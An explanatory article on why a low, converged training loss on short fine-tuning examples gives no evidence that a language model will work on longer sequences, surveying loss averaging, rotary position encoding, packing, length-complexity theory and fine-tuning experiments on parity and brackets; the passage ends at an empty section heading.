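# Why a converged training loss does not show that a fine-tuned model will work on longer sequences

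## What a converged training loss measures

Language models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A developer who wants a model for a particular job usually takes one already trained on a very large body of text and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of that job. The examples tend to be short, and *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) lists the usual reasons: long sequences need more computation and memory, and they are scarce. Users may later supply much longer inputs. Length generalisation is a model's ability to perform its task correctly on sequences longer than any in its training data.

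Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to answer questions about contracts, using training examples of at most 2,000 tokens each (contract, question and answer together). The training loss, which is the model's average prediction error on these examples, falls for a few hours and then flattens at a low value. The team then uses the model on contracts of 20,000 tokens. The model may do well on them, but the flat loss gives the team no reason to expect it, because the average includes no examples longer than 2,000 tokens.

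### The loss and its average over lengths

At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. For a sequence of T tokens, the average is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. A probability of 0.9 on the correct token costs 0.105, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.693, and full certainty in the correct token costs nothing. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, as in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, so a loss of 0.693 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

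Fine-tuning uses the same quantity, usually over fewer tokens. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a guide to a widely used fine-tuning tool, describes the goal as minimising the negative log-likelihood of the target sequence given the input. When the data is split into prompts and completions, the loss counts only the completion by default, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. If the prompt is a 1,900-token contract and the completion is a 40-token answer, the loss is the average over the 40 answer tokens, and the contract is used only as context for predicting them.

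The training loss has converged when further training barely lowers it, though a loss sometimes stays flat for many steps and then drops again. Developers also track the validation loss, which is the average loss on examples they held back from training. If the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, the model is memorising its training examples.

Now sort the training examples by length. Let P(n) be the share of the training data at length n, counted in tokens that enter the loss, and let L(n) be the average loss on those tokens. Then

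$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_n P(n)\,L(n)$$

For the contract model, P(n) is zero for every n above 2,000. The team could measure the loss at 20,000 tokens, L(20,000), but the sum multiplies it by zero, so the training curve would be the same whether that loss was 0.1 or 9. The optimiser follows the slope of this sum, so it gets no signal from those lengths either, and L(20,000) can drift up or down while the curve stays flat.

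A 2,000-token example includes predictions from many shorter contexts, so training covers more context lengths than the list of example lengths suggests. These additional lengths are all below 2,000 tokens, so training still includes no predictions from longer contexts.

If only a few training examples are long, failing on them barely raises the average loss. Suppose 0.1% of the tokens counted in the loss come from 20,000-token contracts, and the loss on those tokens is 5.0 where 0.5 would be good. This adds 0.0045 to the training loss, which normal noise in the loss curve can easily hide.

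The maximum training length may also be lower than the dataset suggests. A copy of the fine-tuning tool's documentation, *sft trainer*, lists a default maximum of 1,024 tokens, and the software cuts off anything past that. If the contract team kept that default, P(n) is zero above 1,024, and some of the team's examples lost their answers.

Changing the data changes P(n), and therefore the sum, even if the model's predictions don't improve at any length. For a similar reason, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns against comparing loss levels between its fine-tuning stages, which had different mixtures of sources and different proportions of counted tokens.

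A validation set does not test longer contracts either if the team makes it in the usual way, by setting aside a random tenth of the examples. That tenth has the same P(n) as the training data, so P(n) is still zero above 2,000 tokens. The validation set is therefore in-distribution, meaning it is drawn from the same distribution as the training data, while the 20,000-token contracts are out-of-distribution. A low validation loss is good evidence about performance on new contracts of up to 2,000 tokens, but not on longer ones.

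Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, put the point as a bound. For a loss that always lies between 0 and B, and m examples, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\cdot \mathrm{TV} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here R is the average loss, and TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A trained model that has memorised its examples can violate the bound even when TV is 0, but replacing the training loss with the validation loss fixes this. Only the middle term matters for length. If no test sequence has a length that occurs in training, TV equals 1 and the bound is at least 2B. The loss cannot exceed B, so the bound doesn't rule out failure on the test sequences, though it doesn't show that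 the model will fail either.

### Four meanings of "longer"

"Longer" can mean at least four things, and a model may handle one and fail at another. The most obvious meaning is more input tokens. If the longest training example has 2,000 tokens, a 20,000-token contract is ten times as long, though the answer to a question about it may still depend on a single clause.

The answer can also be longer. The training loss measures how well the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but in use the model continues from its own output and has to produce the end token, which closes the answer, at the right point. Small error rates also add up. If each token is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a 200-token answer is entirely right 82% of the time and a 2,000-token answer 14% of the time.

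A longer sequence may also mean a problem that takes more steps. *The Imitation Game* (2025) illustrates length generalisation with a model that trains on additions of 10 to 30 digits and still performs well at 30 to 50. Adding digits to these problems lengthens both the input and the answer and increases the number of carries, but these kinds of length can vary separately. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes Sudoku experiments in which the model reasons in segments of similar length in training and testing, while the total amount of reasoning differs by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as much easier than length generalisation proper.

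Zhao and colleagues tested text length and step count separately, using strings of letters that a model had to transform by shifting letters through the alphabet or moving them along the string. Models trained only on four-letter strings did very well on four letters but failed to give exact matches on three or five. They often added or dropped letters to produce four-letter outputs. Models trained on a single number of steps also failed on other numbers. Fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends. This is a harsh test, because a dataset with only one length contains no sign that length can vary, whereas the contract team's examples presumably vary widely in length below their maximum.

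The fourth meaning is the distance between two tokens when one depends on the other. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an attempt to isolate this distance. The experimenters put filler between the evidence and the question, then masked it so that the model could not attend to it and only the distance grew. With 30,000 masked tokens, the performance of the Llama and Mistral models fell by at least 7.9%, and Llama 3's performance fell by 50% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

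*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes what this measures. In its retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 when neutral filler stayed visible and 0.48 to 0.54 when the same filler was masked. The paper attributes the harm to long empty gaps, which never occur in training, and treats it as little evidence about the effect of length itself. Visible filler can also do harm, though. Padding with whitespace to 4,096 tokens cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 59.1% to 36.0%. The paper seems right that masking is a poor stand-in for length, but it does not refute the more useful observation that an unfamiliar gap can do damage at a length where ordinary text does none.

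### Position and packing

Distance matters to a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, because of how it represents order. Its attention mechanism scores each earlier token by multiplying a vector for that token with a vector for the current one. The score alone ignores where the tokens stand, so designers add a position encoding. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced rotary encoding, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common strategy for the standard forms of attention. It splits each vector of d numbers into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair ℓ turns by

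$$\theta_\ell = b^{-2\ell/d}$$

radians per token, where b is a constant called the base and ℓ runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. When the two vectors meet, what remains of the rotations depends only on the difference between the positions, a property that *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) takes as the starting point of the method.

Trouble can start with the pairs that turn slowly. With b = 10,000 and d = 128, the fastest pair turns one radian per token and completes about 318 turns in 2,000 tokens, so training covers every angle many times. The slowest pair turns only about 13 degrees over the same distance. At a distance of 20,000 tokens it has turned 132 degrees, an angle that no example in the contract dataset produces, although the original model's training may have included such angles.

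Training on longer sequences is the natural fix, but packing can make a training log look as if a team has done this when it hasn't. Developers pack several short examples into one long row to avoid wasting computation on padding. *Packing Analysis* (2024) describes the simplest method, which is to join all the conversations with end tokens between them and then cut the stream into rows of the maximum length. The method in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* instead sorts sequences into rows so that they fit with little space left over. With either method, 500-token examples can fill a 20,000-token row.

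Many developers then block attention between examples in the same row, as in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026). With rotary encoding, position affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens, so an example at positions 19,500 to 20,000 of such a row gets the same scores, up to rounding, as it would at the start. Training on it therefore teaches the model nothing about long distances, even though its positions reach 20,000. Without the block, the model can attend to distant tokens, but they belong to unrelated examples, so it can learn at most to ignore them.

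Developers differ on whether to block attention between documents packed into the same row. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that Llama 3's developers found this blocking important only when they continued training on very long sequences, and that DeepSeek-V3's developers packed documents without it. With or without blocking, packing does not turn short examples into long ones. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), which describes small Romanian models trained on fables, says the fables were packed into 2,048-token blocks partly to "expose models to long-range dependencies". But a fable's ending depends on its own beginning, so the dependencies are only as long as the fable. For the same reason, the n in P(n) has to be the length of the example, not of the row.

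Two benchmark suites are commonly used to measure how much real long text adds. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses synthetic tasks of adjustable length: finding planted facts, tracing chains of variables, picking out the most frequent words and answering questions despite distracting paragraphs. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combines synthetic recall with six applied categories, such as summarisation and question answering over long documents, at lengths up to 128K tokens (K means 1,024).

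Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Long Documents Matter?*, continued pretraining models on 20 billion tokens in 256K-token sequences. One version packed only short documents into the sequences, and another replaced 34% of the tokens with randomly chosen, naturally long documents. On RULER at 256K, adding the long documents raised Qwen3-8B's score from 67.4 to 73.1 and OLMo 3-7B's from 43.7 to 53.1. These gains came from continued pretraining, so their size may not carry over to fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B also did fairly well with only packed short documents, though part of its score may reflect what the base model could already do.

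### What a testable claim has to name

The claim that a model "works on long documents" is too vague for any result to contradict. In RULER, Hsieh and colleagues more precisely define a model's effective length as the longest tested length at which its average score over 13 tasks exceeds 85.6%, the score of Llama2-7B at 4K. By that standard, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has an effective length of 32K, although its claimed length is 128K. It scored 87.4% at 32K and 84.7% at 64K, so lowering the threshold by one point would double its effective length to 64K.

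The choice of task matters at least as much. Yen and colleagues compared 59 models and found that synthetic retrieval did not reliably predict performance on applied tasks, and that their task categories correlated only weakly with one another. The contract team could therefore infer little about how the model would perform in its own use from a good retrieval score at 32K.

A test can refute a claim only if the claim specifies the task, the range of lengths, the score and the threshold. For the contract model, the claim might be that at least 90% of answers match the reference exactly when the question can be answered from a single clause and the contract is 15,000 to 25,000 tokens long.

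## Why a perfect fit leaves longer sequences undecided

Even a training loss of zero would not establish the contract team's claim about contracts of 15,000 tokens or more. Many different rules can fit a set of short examples perfectly and still give different answers on every longer one, so the loss on the short examples cannot distinguish between them.

### Two rules with the same loss

A model reads a string of bits and has to output its parity, which is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The training strings have 1 to 20 bits. Rule A computes the parity of the whole string. Rule B computes the parity of only the first 20 bits.

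No training string is longer than 20 bits, so the two rules always give the same answer in training, and a model that followed either with full certainty would have a training loss of zero. On a 25-bit string with three ones among its first 20 bits and one among its last five, rule A gives 0 and rule B gives 1. Rule B is right exactly when the bits after the twentieth contain an even number of ones, which happens in half of random strings. Its accuracy therefore drops from 100% at 20 bits to 50% at 21 bits and beyond.

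The loss on longer strings can be worse than 0.693, the loss from giving each answer a probability of 0.5. If the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99, its training loss is 0.010 under either rule. On longer strings, the loss stays at 0.010 under rule A but averages 2.31 under rule B, because rule B gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 on half of those strings.

More short training sequences don't help distinguish the rules. There are 2,097,150 bitstrings of 1 to 20 bits, and a team could train on nearly all of them, validate on the rest and repeat the run with ten seeds without seeing a string on which the rules differ. A single 21-bit string ending in 1 would rule out B, but not a rule that reads the first 21 bits. For any maximum training length, some rule fits perfectly up to that length and does no better than chance beyond it. Researchers have found rules in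 trained models that work only at the trained lengths.

Most people would choose rule A because it is simpler. One way to measure simplicity is to count the states each rule needs as a finite automaton, a machine that reads the string once, bit by bit, and keeps only its current state. Rule A needs two states, one for odd and one for even. Rule B needs 41 because it must also track its position up to the twentieth bit. A learner that always chose the smallest automaton consistent with its data would choose rule A. That would be correct for parity but wrong for a checksum that covers only a file's 20-bit header, even though the training examples for the two tasks would be identical.

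### How long the training strings would have to be

If the correct rule can be arbitrarily complicated, no training length is enough. Suppose, then, that it has a description of at most c symbols in some programming language. Only finitely many rules have descriptions that short, so some finite string length must be enough to tell them all apart. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* introduced the name length complexity for the training length that a learner needs in this situation. In terms of pairs of rules, it is

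$$f(c)=\max_{R\neq R'}\ \min\{\,|w| : R(w)\neq R'(w)\,\}$$

where R and R′ range over the rules with descriptions of size at most c, and |w| is the length of the string w. For each pair of different rules, one finds the shortest string on which they disagree. The largest length that comes up is f(c). If a model implements a rule of size at most c and gives the right answer on every string up to length f(c), it gives the right answer on all strings.

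For automata, the required length is modest. If we know in advance that n states are enough for the correct rule, seeing the correct output for every string of up to 2n − 2 symbols is enough to identify it. Parity needs two states, so this means every string of up to 2 bits. Rule B has 41 states, so it means every string of up to 80 bits.

For other kinds of rule, f(c) exists but no algorithm can compute an upper limit for it. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* proves that a computable limit exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same rule. If the limit is computable, an algorithm can decide this by comparing the two descriptions on every string up to that length. Conversely, an algorithm that decides this can be used to discard the matching pairs among all descriptions up to size c. A search will then find the shortest string that separates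 each remaining pair, and the length of the longest such string gives the limit. No algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as programming language syntax, define the same rule, so they have no computable limit.

To ask the same question about transformers, theorists need a language for the rules that transformers can compute. C-RASP is a small language of this kind, built around counting. A program is a list of lines without loops, and each line is true or false at each position in the string. A line can check the current symbol, count the positions so far at which an earlier line was true, compare such counts, or combine earlier lines with "and" and "not". Counting suits attention because a transformer that attends evenly to the earlier tokens computes the fraction of them that have some property.

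A C-RASP program can check for "more a's than b's" with a single comparison of two counts. To check that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep, a program must verify that the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4 at every position, and 0 at the end. It checks every position by counting the positions that break this condition and requiring that count to be zero. Because it has to count brackets to find those positions, the program has a depth of two.

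Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that the length complexity of C-RASP has no computable upper bound, even for programs of depth two. C-RASP programs define the same languages as transformers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, so the result also applies to two-layer transformers of that type. There is therefore no formula for calculating, from the size of such a model, a training length that is always sufficient.

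The proof works by hiding equations inside programs. A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation whose solutions must be whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether a solution exists. Yang and colleagues turn any Diophantine equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution. They first break the equation into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z, and let the number of times a letter occurs stand for the value of a variable. The first two kinds of step are then simple comparisons of counts. A product needs a pattern, so that 2 × 3 = 6 becomes

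xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

with two x's, three y's and six z's (the spaces are only for legibility). At every y, the program checks that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, and at every Y it checks that the z's and Z's are level. These checks force each block to repeat the length of the opening run of x's. The full program joins the steps with separators and checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

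This program and one that rejects every string define the same rule unless the equation has a solution. If it does, they differ only on strings that spell out a solution, and these may be enormously long. If there were a computable limit on the length of the shortest such string, an algorithm could decide whether any Diophantine equation has a solution by trying every string up to that limit. Matiyasevich's theorem rules out such an algorithm, so no computable limit exists.

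This worst-case result rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that any particular task needs long examples, and nobody has a reason to think that questions about contracts involve unsolvable equations. For some restricted classes of program, a sufficient example length is known. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* gives one of order T² for C-RASP programs of depth one, where T is the largest constant in the program, and it also covers some programs of depth two. The two results are consistent because, as Yang and colleagues point out, those depth-two programs cannot contain added constants such as the 4 in the bracket example.

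Real hardware also rounds the numbers inside attention, and for transformers with this rounding, Yang and colleagues did find a computable limit. It is exponential in the size of the program, and they show that it cannot be much lower in the worst case. Consider the rule "the string contains at least 2^p a's". The program is short because writing 2^p takes only about p bits, but on every string of fewer than 2^p symbols it gives the same output as a rule that always outputs "no". With p = 20, a developer could test every string of up to a million symbols and see only "no". For a transformer, the exponent grows with its precision, width and depth, so for a language model with thousands of dimensions, no dataset could contain sequences long enough to provide this guarantee.

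### A few long strings or many short ones

These limits assume a learner that sees every string up to some length. A real dataset contains only a sample of those strings, so the number of examples matters as well as their maximum length. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to add 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could generalise to 60 digits, and beyond a certain point more examples made little difference.

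Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, bound the error in terms of both the number of training strings, N, and their length, K. Their theory covers transformers that round everywhere, including inside attention. An automaton can compare the trained model with a second transformer that computes the correct rule as both read the same string one symbol at a time. For these transformers, the automaton never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state at most some number C of times before it settles. Once it has settled, the two transformers have either already disagreed or will never disagree on any continuation of the string. A training string that ends before the automaton settles can leave a later disagreement undetected.

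If the symbols come at random from an alphabet of s letters, each one moves an unsettled automaton forward with probability at least 1/s. The chance that a string of K symbols reaches the settled stage is then at least

$$a(K)=\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K,1/s)\ge C\big)$$

which is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries. For a model that fits all N training strings exactly, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

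$$\text{error}\ \le\ \frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B_\delta}{N\,a(K)}$$

on random strings of any maximum length from K upwards. The factor B_δ grows with the size of the model, the complexity of the correct rule and the confidence required. For given values of these, the guarantee depends only on the product N·a(K). With two letters and C = 10, keeping this product at 1,000 takes the following amounts of data.

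| Training length K | a(K) | Strings needed | Total symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024,000 | 10,240,000 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1,700 | 34,000 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 1,022 | 30,700 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Past 30, increasing the length further has almost no benefit, and adding more strings helps more. Below 10, a(K) is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of strings. Henry and colleagues also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form for some families of rules, so the trade-off is not just an artifact of a loose proof.

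If contracts behaved even somewhat similarly, a modest number of long ones could be more useful than a large number of short ones, even though the long ones would barely change the training loss.

Henry and colleagues tested the trade-off by using ordinary training to teach small transformers to decide whether a string contained at least k alternating blocks of a's and b's, whether every letter of a k-letter alphabet had appeared, or which letters had earlier followed the current one. They tried ten seeds for each setting and trained for up to 2,000 passes through the data or until the loss fell below 0.00001. They discarded every run that made any mistake on its training strings, so all the remaining runs had perfect training accuracy. On strings five times as long, these runs reached 75% accuracy only for some combinations of N and K. For the same total number of tokens, the best combinations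 usually had fewer, longer strings.

Longer strings still helped in a control that held fixed the total number of positions at which the model has to give an answer, so having more of these positions does not alone explain the gain. Larger values of k required longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained model had no consistent effect, although extra layers made generalisation substantially worse on the alphabet task. Some of the plotted results may rest on a single seed, because runs without a perfect fit were excluded.

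The theorem needs assumptions that a fine-tuned language model does not meet. The transformers have no position encoding, although an extension allows attention restricted to a fixed window of recent tokens. The model must fit its training strings exactly. Those strings must be uniformly random, or at least every letter must always have some minimum chance of coming next, unlike in a contract. The idealised learner draws at random from all the weight settings that fit or, with a weaker bound, takes any of them. Parity falls outside the theory because its automaton keeps switching between odd and even. Henry and colleagues also say their constants are too large to give realistic numbers, so the theorem supports the shape of the trade-off, but a team cannot use it to work out how many long contracts to collect.

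### Which rules training favours

A sceptic could reply that the parity example applies equally to tasks on which models do generalise to longer sequences, since every task has rules that fit up to the training length and fail just beyond it. Training is not equally likely to produce each rule that fits. If it tends to produce rules that keep working at greater lengths, the existence of rules that fail matters much less.

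There is good evidence for this on some tasks. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjecture that a transformer trained to near-optimal performance is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must exist for the task, and the training data must be diverse enough that no shorter program fits them while failing elsewhere. RASP-L is a relative of C-RASP that allows almost no arithmetic on positions. This RASP-L conjecture is based on the simple idea that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data.

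Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch. Models trained to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect at 100. Models trained to copy strings of up to 40 tokens, with no token repeated, were perfect at 50. Sorting and finding the most frequent symbol also generalised to longer inputs. But models trained on addition or parity did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than the longest in training, and copying failed when the strings contained repeated tokens. Even counting did not generalise when all the training sequences had the same length.

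Changing the answer format could reverse the outcome. When the model wrote out the running parity step by step, with markers to help it find its place, most runs were perfect on 50-bit strings once the training strings were longer than 35 bits. The question was the same, but predicting each token now took only a simple step.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. This learner is given the correct output for every string up to half its maximum length n. Among the transformers that match all of these outputs, it picks one with almost the lowest penalty, where the penalty rises with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and any attention to distant positions based on their position alone. If one C-RASP program solves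 the task at all lengths, the chosen transformer is correct on every string up to length n once n passes some threshold N₀. This is because the penalty limits the learner to finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length. Once the training strings are long enough to include a mistake by every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

The theorem gives no value for N₀, and Yang and colleagues showed that no computable value covers every C-RASP program. The predictions still did well in practice. Huang and colleagues trained models on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Models generalised on those 13 languages but not on the other four. However, the experimenters chose their training settings for good performance at lengths up to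 100, so the successes at 101 to 150 do not show that someone who saw only the loss at lengths up to 50 would have obtained the same models.

Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, which is rule A. A C-RASP program can compute rule B by counting the ones among the first 20 positions and checking whether the result is 1, 3, 5 or any other odd number up to 19. Yet rule A is far simpler when measured by the number of states in an automaton. A person's sense of which rule is the natural one is therefore a poor guide to what a transformer will learn.

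For some tasks, the definition alone can show whether transformers will generalise to longer sequences. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) fully characterises the regular languages (those that a finite automaton can recognise) on which transformers generalise in this way, and gives an algorithm for deciding whether a given regular language is one of them.

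Transformers may fail to generalise on a task even when a program for it exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that large transformers with random initial weights tend to mix many computations together, so training may not easily find a short program even if there is one. Parity on strings with a limited number of ones, for example, has a C-RASP program for any limit, yet transformers fail to generalise on it even when the limit is only 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the length of the program, which has to list the permitted counts one by one. Their upper bound on the number of training examples is exponential in the limit, but only polynomial in k for checking that a string has more than k a's. The explanation fits the experiments, but, as they acknowledge, an upper bound cannot show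 that so many examples are necessary.

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, tried to measure the preference directly. For a one-layer transformer with weights in a fixed range, they calculated the share of all possible weight settings that solve a task exactly at length n. As n grows, the share stays constant for reporting the first symbol, shrinks like 1/(n log n) for deciding whether ones are in the majority, and shrinks like 1/n³ for looking up the symbol at a given position. At ten times the length, the share for lookup is therefore roughly a thousandth as large. They trained models on lengths up to 51 and tested them at ten times that length. Accuracy was 100% for the first symbol, 83% for the majority and 60% for lookup, with chance at 50%. A redesigned model whose share for lookup shrinks only like 1/n reached 85% on that task.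 The share does not predict accuracy perfectly, since one variant did slightly better on the majority task than its fast-shrinking share would suggest.

To predict whether a model will generalise to longer sequences, a developer needs to know which rules solve the task at all lengths, and which of the rules that fit the training data training tends to reach. The loss value shows neither. Zhou and colleagues aimed for near-optimal training performance in every experiment, yet their models generalised on copying tasks without repeated tokens and failed on those with them. Training speed was a little more informative, because tasks with short RASP-L programs also tended to train faster, but a team with a single loss curve has nothing to compare it with.

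Nobody has written a C-RASP program for answering questions about contracts, and these theories mostly describe small transformers trained from scratch. A fine-tuned model starts with weights that already encode a lot about language, often including long texts. That earlier training may favour a rule that works on long contracts or one that fails on them, and fine-tuning on short contracts can leave either in place.

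## What happens when language models are fine-tuned on short examples

In 2022, a group at Google tested whether pretraining on a huge body of text pushes fine-tuning towards rules that work at every length, and the results were discouraging. Later studies, on newer models and more ordinary tasks, have found both failures and successes.

### Parity and short programs

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning four sizes of LaMDA, a Google language model, from 244 million to 64 billion parameters. One task was parity, with training strings of 10 to 21 bits (the paper's appendix gives 3 to 20) and test strings of 3 to 40. The other was variable assignment, in which the model read a short Python program and had to give the value of the last variable. Each line of the program set or changed a true-or-false variable. Training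 programs had 3 to 8 operations and test programs had up to 19. Only the answer counted toward the loss. Training continued until accuracy on held-out examples of the trained lengths had settled, which took about 20,000 steps.

Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect at the trained lengths and fell rapidly at longer ones. Model size made little difference, although the largest model had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest. The experimenters also trained models on programs with their lines in random order. Nobody can execute such a program, so these models could only use rough clues, such as which operations appeared. On programs of more than 8 operations, the models trained on intact programs did no better than the models trained on shuffled ones.

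Longer strings and programs have more tokens and take more steps to process. To separate these effects, Anil and colleagues fixed every parity string at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones. Models trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones were 100% accurate in that range and no better than chance, on average, outside it. Unfamiliar positions can't explain this failure, because every string had the same length.

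The average also hides swings in accuracy between almost 100% and 0% from one count of ones to the next. Outside the trained range, the model tended to give one fixed answer when ones clearly outnumbered zeros and the other when zeros outnumbered ones. All strings with the same number of ones have the same parity, so a fixed answer that is right for every string with 25 ones is wrong for every string with 26. Someone who tested a single count could therefore have seen a perfect score.

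The models did generalise to longer programs in one sense. In an experiment with more varied programs, difficulty depended less on the number of lines than on the length of the longest chain leading to the answer, in which each line depended on the one before. Programs with 20 operations, more than any in training, were about as easy as shorter ones with equally long chains.

Anil and colleagues also compared runs on parity that differed only in learning rate and batch size. The runs reached roughly the same loss at the trained lengths, but their accuracy at other lengths differed greatly.

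### Written-out working

A scratchpad is text in which a model writes out its intermediate steps before answering. For parity, the model writes the running parity after each bit. For variable assignment, it copies the program and adds a comment after each line giving the variable's new value. In work by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, small transformers generalised on parity when they used this kind of scratchpad.

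LaMDA models fine-tuned with scratchpads still failed on longer problems. On long parity strings, they made mistakes even in the first few scratchpad steps, which are the same kind of step as in every training example. A model that had learned to process one bit at a time would have got those steps right regardless of how many bits followed.

Anil and colleagues padded the strings and the working so that the total length and the distance to the relevant bit stayed similar to those in training. This helped, but large failures remained. When they instead masked every token that the current step did not need, the models got perfect accuracy on longer strings. The models could evidently carry out the steps but could not pick out the right bit from among more irrelevant ones.

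Prompting worked better than fine-tuning here. The experimenters put a few solved examples in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. They also rephrased parity as a story about a coin that some people flip and others don't. Given examples with only a few flips, a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model could write out the coin's state for 20 flips, with accuracy the paper calls "highly nontrivial". The paper summarises the combinations as follows, where the trained lengths for prompting are the lengths of the examples in the prompt.

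| Method | At trained lengths | At greater lengths | Improves with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | near-perfect | poor | no |
| Prompting | poor | poor | no |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | near-perfect | poor | no |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | near-perfect | poor | no |
| Prompting and scratchpad | fair | fair | yes |
| All three | near-perfect | near-perfect, but only on some tasks | yes |

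On the coin task, fine-tuning with a scratchpad but no examples in the prompt raised accuracy on short problems and lowered it on the longest ones, compared with prompting the original model. Fine-tuning had weakened an ability the model already had. Keeping solved examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy at all lengths.

The same method did not help on variable assignment. Anil and colleagues suggest that this is because LaMDA could already do the coin task from a prompt but had to learn variable assignment during fine-tuning. To test this, they rewrote the coin task in an artificial notation that the original model handled badly, and the fine-tuned model again failed on longer problems. This supports their explanation, though it is only one check.

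A more recent success came from changing the working itself. *The Imitation Game* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on working that programs had generated by imitating a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The working proceeds in the smallest possible steps and fetches the data each step needs, which reduces the searching that had caused LaMDA's scratchpads to fail. The fine-tuned model did much better on problems that needed more steps and more working than its training examples, and it outperformed DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model. The method requires a program that can already solve the task, and nobody has one for questions about contracts.

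### Brackets at 512 times the training length

*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger jump in length. The model reads a string of brackets of 30 types, nested at most five deep. After each token, it has to name the bracket that would close the most recent bracket still open, or give an asterisk if none is open. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, on 10,000 random strings of at most 40 tokens. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They ran three seeds and used a validation set to choose when to stop.

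The model was accurate at the trained lengths, but its accuracy fell to nearly 50% at 20,480 tokens. These inputs were longer than those in training but no more deeply nested.

Takashiro and colleagues call 50% the chance rate, although a random guess among 30 brackets and an asterisk would be right only about 3% of the time. The test strings explain the figure. They open a few brackets and then repeat a single pair indefinitely, as in

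[ …

After each "(", the answer is ")", which the model can predict from the last token alone, but after each ")", the answer is "]", which depends on the bracket at the start. A model that was right only at the positions after "(" would score 50%, and this is probably close to what happened.

The training strings were random and the long test strings were repetitive, so they differed in more than length. The description of the protocol suggests that the model was also accurate on short repetitive strings, in which case repetition alone could not explain the fall in accuracy. But the long repetitive strings also require the model to remember one bracket for thousands of tokens, which long random strings might require less often. Testing the same model on random strings of 20,480 tokens would help separate the effect of length from that of repetition.

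A recurrent model with only about 1.4 million parameters, which carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, trained on the same kind of short strings and kept about 80% accuracy up to 100,000 tokens. The short strings therefore contained enough information for some models, and Qwen's failure came at least partly from what it tends to learn from them.

### Short documents in training, long ones in use

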